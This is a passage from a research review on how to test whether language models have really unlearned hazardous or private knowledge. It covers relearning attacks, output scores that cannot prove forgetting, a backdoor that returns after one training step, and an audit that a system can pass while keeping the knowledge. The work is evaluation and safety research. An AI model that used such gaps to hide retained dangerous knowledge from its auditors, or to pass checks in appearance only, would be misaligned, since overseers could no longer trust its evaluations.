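The original dataset held about 137 million tokens of biology, so the filtered models needed more than 60% of that amount to catch up, while the RMU model needed less than 10%. The RMU model must have kept much knowledge that the filtered models never had. Shilov and colleagues' method, SGTM, took as long to catch up as the more heavily filtered model.

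Roland and colleagues made a similar comparison with models of 800 million parameters, trained on general text and small amounts of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. After trying to remove these subjects, they trained the models on the removed material, as an attacker might. The model unlearned with MaxEnt recovered to nearly the level of a model trained on everything. The filtered models recovered much less, and so did GRAM with its modules deleted. Roland and colleagues conclude that MaxEnt had suppressed the subjects rather than removed them. In larger models, the attacker recovered even less after filtering or GRAM, relative to an ordinary model of the same size.

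Lee and colleagues' *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* provides the most direct evidence against relying on output tests. They trained their bilingual model to imitate the outputs of the English-only reference model, which is about as close to ideal unlearning as output training can get. The bilingual model became about as bad at predicting Korean as the reference model, but with a little further training on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the reference model learned it.

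Lee and colleagues then trained a new network, starting from random weights, on the same outputs. It behaved like the first imitator but relearned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. The two imitators had nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from what was in the weights before the imitation began. The experiment also suggests that one remedy is to unlearn first and then train a fresh network on the unlearned model's outputs, though this takes far more compute than ordinary unlearning.

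### Can the test supply the answers?

Feng and colleagues object that tests of this kind can put knowledge into a model that researchers then mistake for knowledge it already had. Part of their evidence is that Phi-1.5 improved on TOFU questions about authors it had never seen. If an unlearned model had improved by the same amount, researchers might have concluded that it still remembered those authors.

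They raise the same objection to the string of text that the Enhanced GCG attack adds to each question. The string has 100 tokens, each chosen from about 32,000, so it can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Storing the answer to a four-option question takes two bits. Feng and colleagues estimate that storing the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 biology questions would take some 1,430 bits, and the string is long enough to hold them all. However, the researchers who designed the attack found the string using fewer than ten questions, whose answers contain less than 20 bits. The search also compares the unlearned model with the original, which could add a little more information to the string. The string could plausibly contain a general trick for the exam, but it is very unlikely to contain the answers to hundreds of questions that the search never used.

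The best reply to the objection is a control. Researchers can put a model that never learned the facts through the same retraining and compare the results:

surviving knowledge = accuracy of the unlearned model − accuracy of the ignorant model, both after retraining

Phi-1.5 is the ignorant model for TOFU, and its improvement is the amount to subtract. Deeb and Roger's figure of 31.2% serves the same purpose for the invented birth years. They had no ignorant model for the other three sets and relied on choosing facts that give no clues to one another. This seems safe for the years of historical events, but it is less safe for WMDP, because retraining on hundreds of exam questions could teach a model to use clues in the options. One of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could serve as the control for WMDP.

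Another reply is to retrain on material unrelated to the subject. Feng and colleagues describe an earlier result in which an RMU model scored 29.9% on WMDP biology, then 62.4% after training on five examples from the retain set. The original model scored 64.4%. Five unrelated examples could not have taught the model the answers to several hundred biology questions.

An August 2026 study used school mathematics problems in the same way on six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B. The original model scored 73% on WMDP biology. Training on the mathematics problems raised the RMU version's score from 28% to 70%, while its MMLU score fell by three points. A version trained to answer "I don't know" gained only five points. The gradient-difference version rose from 26% to 54%, but its MMLU score also rose, from 25% to 55%, so the training had repaired a badly damaged model. Mathematics problems do not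 teach biology, so some of that model's biology knowledge had probably survived, although a repaired model would also be better at using clues in the answer options.

A reader of Roger's post raised a different objection. Suppose someone removed everything about Harry Potter from a model, and nothing else. The rest of the model might still be arranged to fit the missing information, so a little retraining could restore it. The model would then fail the test even though the information had been removed.

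Roger replies that such a hole would be no safer than the knowledge itself, since an attacker could fill it just as easily. For example, if a method replaced every fact with its opposite, anyone who noticed could reverse the answers. The objection is stronger when the retraining covers connected material, because some facts about a story help a reader infer others. With independent facts, a hole can reveal the held-out answers only if its shape encodes them, in which case the method never removed the information.

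### Recovered accuracy and recovered knowledge

A rise in exam accuracy can exaggerate how much knowledge has returned, just as a fall can exaggerate how much is lost. The August 2026 study examined this too, without retraining the models. The experimenter cancelled one direction in their internal representations, chosen by comparing each unlearned model with the original on forget text. Accuracy rose from 28% to 54% for RMU and from 34% to 58% for a variant of RMU.

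The experimenter then read the models' explanations for a sample of the answers that had changed. The reasoning supported the correct answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for the variant. In the other cases, the explanation contradicted the chosen option, did not support it or was incoherent. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, because a model that reshuffles its guesses will turn some wrong answers into right ones.

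But the figures of 40% and 47% also understate the recovery, because even on questions that the models had answered correctly throughout, their reasoning was sound only 63% and 60% of the time. Unlearning had damaged the models' ability to explain their answers. The samples were small, so these percentages are rough.

Feng and colleagues found that the question format can even reverse a comparison between methods. They searched for the shortest addition to each WMDP question that would make a model answer correctly, and counted how often a short one was enough. When the models had to choose an option, short additions worked slightly less often on the RMU and NPO versions of Zephyr-7B than on the original model. When the models had to write out the answer, short additions worked more often on the NPO version than on the original. Unlearning cannot have added knowledge of biology, so the measure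 must partly reflect how easily odd prompts can steer a model. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results in several formats, along with a limit on how much information the test itself may supply.

### What formal unlearning requires

Retraining tests can expose hidden knowledge, but certifying that unlearning succeeded requires a definition of success. The usual definition compares unlearning with retraining from scratch. Suppose a developer trained a model on a dataset D and must now delete F, one part of that dataset. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods into three classes.

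- An exact method produces the same model as training on D without F. If training involves chance, the two procedures must produce every possible model with the same probability.
- A certified method produces a model that is statistically close to a retrained one.
- A heuristic method comes with no guarantee.

The standard way to define "close" comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result can reveal about individual records. For every set S of possible models, it requires

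P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other. A small ε means that nobody could reliably tell which procedure had produced the model.

RMU, gradient difference and LIRA are heuristic methods, and nobody has proved a bound of this kind for them. An exam score could not establish one, because the definition concerns the probabilities of all the models a procedure might produce, and a score describes only one of those models.

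The definition also requires a list of what to delete, which nobody has for a whole subject. Deleting one document exactly would still leave a fact in place if another document contained it.

Deeb and Roger give a definition based on facts instead of documents. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but imagine that it could have been either, and that the training text would have changed to match. Let Y be the answer and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has fully removed the fact if

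I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, someone who examined the weights with unlimited skill would learn nothing about which year was right. This is close to what people mean when they say that a model has lost a fact, but nobody can compute it for a large model. Deeb and Roger use accuracy after retraining as an approximation. High accuracy shows that the mutual information is high, but low accuracy only suggests that it is low.

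### Why no output score can prove forgetting

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no score based only on a model's outputs can show that information is gone from inside it. The proof takes four steps.

1. Choose any score that depends only on outputs. Multiple-choice accuracy and free-response cross-entropy both qualify, since they are calculated from the probabilities a model gives to tokens.
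2. Take a model g that does as well as possible on this score, such as one retrained without the forget data. Its last step multiplies a list of internal features, h(x), by a matrix of weights V and adds a constant b, so its output is V·h(x) + b.
3. Build a wider model that also computes all the features of the original model, k(x), and multiplies them by zero. Its output is V·h(x) + 0·k(x) + b.
4. This equals the output of g on every possible input, so the wider model gets the same score. But its last hidden layer contains everything that the original model's last hidden layer did, and a simple classifier trained on that layer could recover it.

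The score cannot distinguish a model that never had the information from one that still holds it. Adding questions or combining several output scores does not help, because the two models give the same output to every question.

The proof assumes that the model may have extra width. An auditor who knew how large the model should be could notice the added branch or see the zeros. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note an exception in which an auditor who already knows a model's features, and is missing only the last, linear step, can determine the whole model from enough outputs. The proof therefore shows that output scores offer no general guarantee that the knowledge is gone, but it does not show that ordinary unlearned models hide knowledge in this way.

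The construction works for language models too, because their last step also multiplies internal features by a matrix to get a raw score for each token. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested only image classifiers, but Lee and colleagues found something similar in a bilingual language model with no added branch. Its outputs came close to those of a model that had never learned Korean, but it relearned the language quickly.

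How much this matters depends on who has access to the weights. If a model gave the same output as a retrained one on every input, no jailbreak could extract the missing knowledge. But an exam covers only a few thousand of an unlimited number of prompts, so it cannot establish that the outputs always match. Someone with the weights could also retrain the model. Multiplying the old features by zero keeps them out of the answers, but the zeros are ordinary weights, and the first mistakes during retraining would start to change them.

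Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed such a return in a network that had learned a backdoor from altered images: a small patch on a picture made it give the answer an attacker wanted. Editing the last layer cut the attack's success rate from about 95% to 1.5%, but a single training step on 120 normal and 8 altered images brought it back to 97%. The same step left a network without the backdoor at 1% to 2%, so the eight altered images were not enough to teach the backdoor from scratch.

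They recommend comparing an unlearned model's internal representations, layer by layer, with those of several retrained models. The goal is to match the retrained models rather than to remove every trace, because even a model that has never seen a handwritten 3 represents it somewhat differently from other digits. When they made a small network forget the digit 3 in 14 ways, almost every method reduced accuracy on it to 0.6% or less. However, none of the heuristic methods matched the retrained networks on every internal measure. Some erased less than retraining would have, and others erased more. Even a perfect match would not prove that the knowledge is gone, because it would cover only the measures that the researchers chose.

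### Auditing the procedure

An alternative is to check how a developer produced the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show what this can achieve in a simple case. They fix the features of an image classifier before looking at any data, and then calculate the final weights with a formula:

W = (G + λI)⁻¹B

G and B are sums with one term for each training image, λ is a constant and I is the identity matrix. To delete an image, the method subtracts its terms from both sums and solves the equation again. Algebra guarantees that the result is the same as retraining without the image. The full system also makes choices, such as the value of λ, so it rechecks every choice that the deletion could have changed. The result matched full retraining in all 2,400 deletion requests, apart from rounding errors.

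This guarantee does not depend on how the classifier behaves. An auditor could check it by rerunning the calculation, and a tendency to answer A would not affect the result. But the classifier is only 49% accurate on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Using features from a large pretrained network raises accuracy to 98%, but the guarantee then does not cover anything that network learned from its own training data. Exact deletion can also weaken privacy, because someone who has the models from before and after a deletion can often work out which records the developer removed.

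A language model learns nearly everything through gradient training, so nobody can subtract a document from it in this way. An audit would have to cover the training run. The developer could show which documents the filter excluded and let an auditor check the code, the data and samples of the saved training steps. Sound records would show that the model had never trained on the excluded documents, which no exam can show. They would not show that the model lacks knowledge of cybersecurity, since even a filtered model can learn some of the subject. The developer would also have to pay for a new training run.

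The word "auditable" does not always refer to a check of this kind. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want companies to give users evidence that a deletion took place. Their audit takes the answers in the deleted data and calculates, for each one,

G = average over tokens of (log p in the original model − log p in the unlearned model)

This is the same as the rise in free-response cross-entropy. A model passes if the rise is reliably larger for deleted answers than for retained ones. The company has both models and does the calculation itself.

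When a method fails this audit, Tiwary and colleagues train the model further until cross-entropy on the deleted answers has risen by about 6 nats, with little change on the retained answers. They write that evidence of deletion "can be constructed by design". The constructed model that favours a stray symbol could pass in the same way while retaining every fact.

In the final system, the original model drafts each reply, and the unlearned model is used only to check it. The system rejects a draft if the unlearned model assigns it a much lower probability than the original does, and the original model then writes another without the rejected words. The audit score is excellent, and users may never see the material that was meant to be deleted, but the company is still running the model that learned it.
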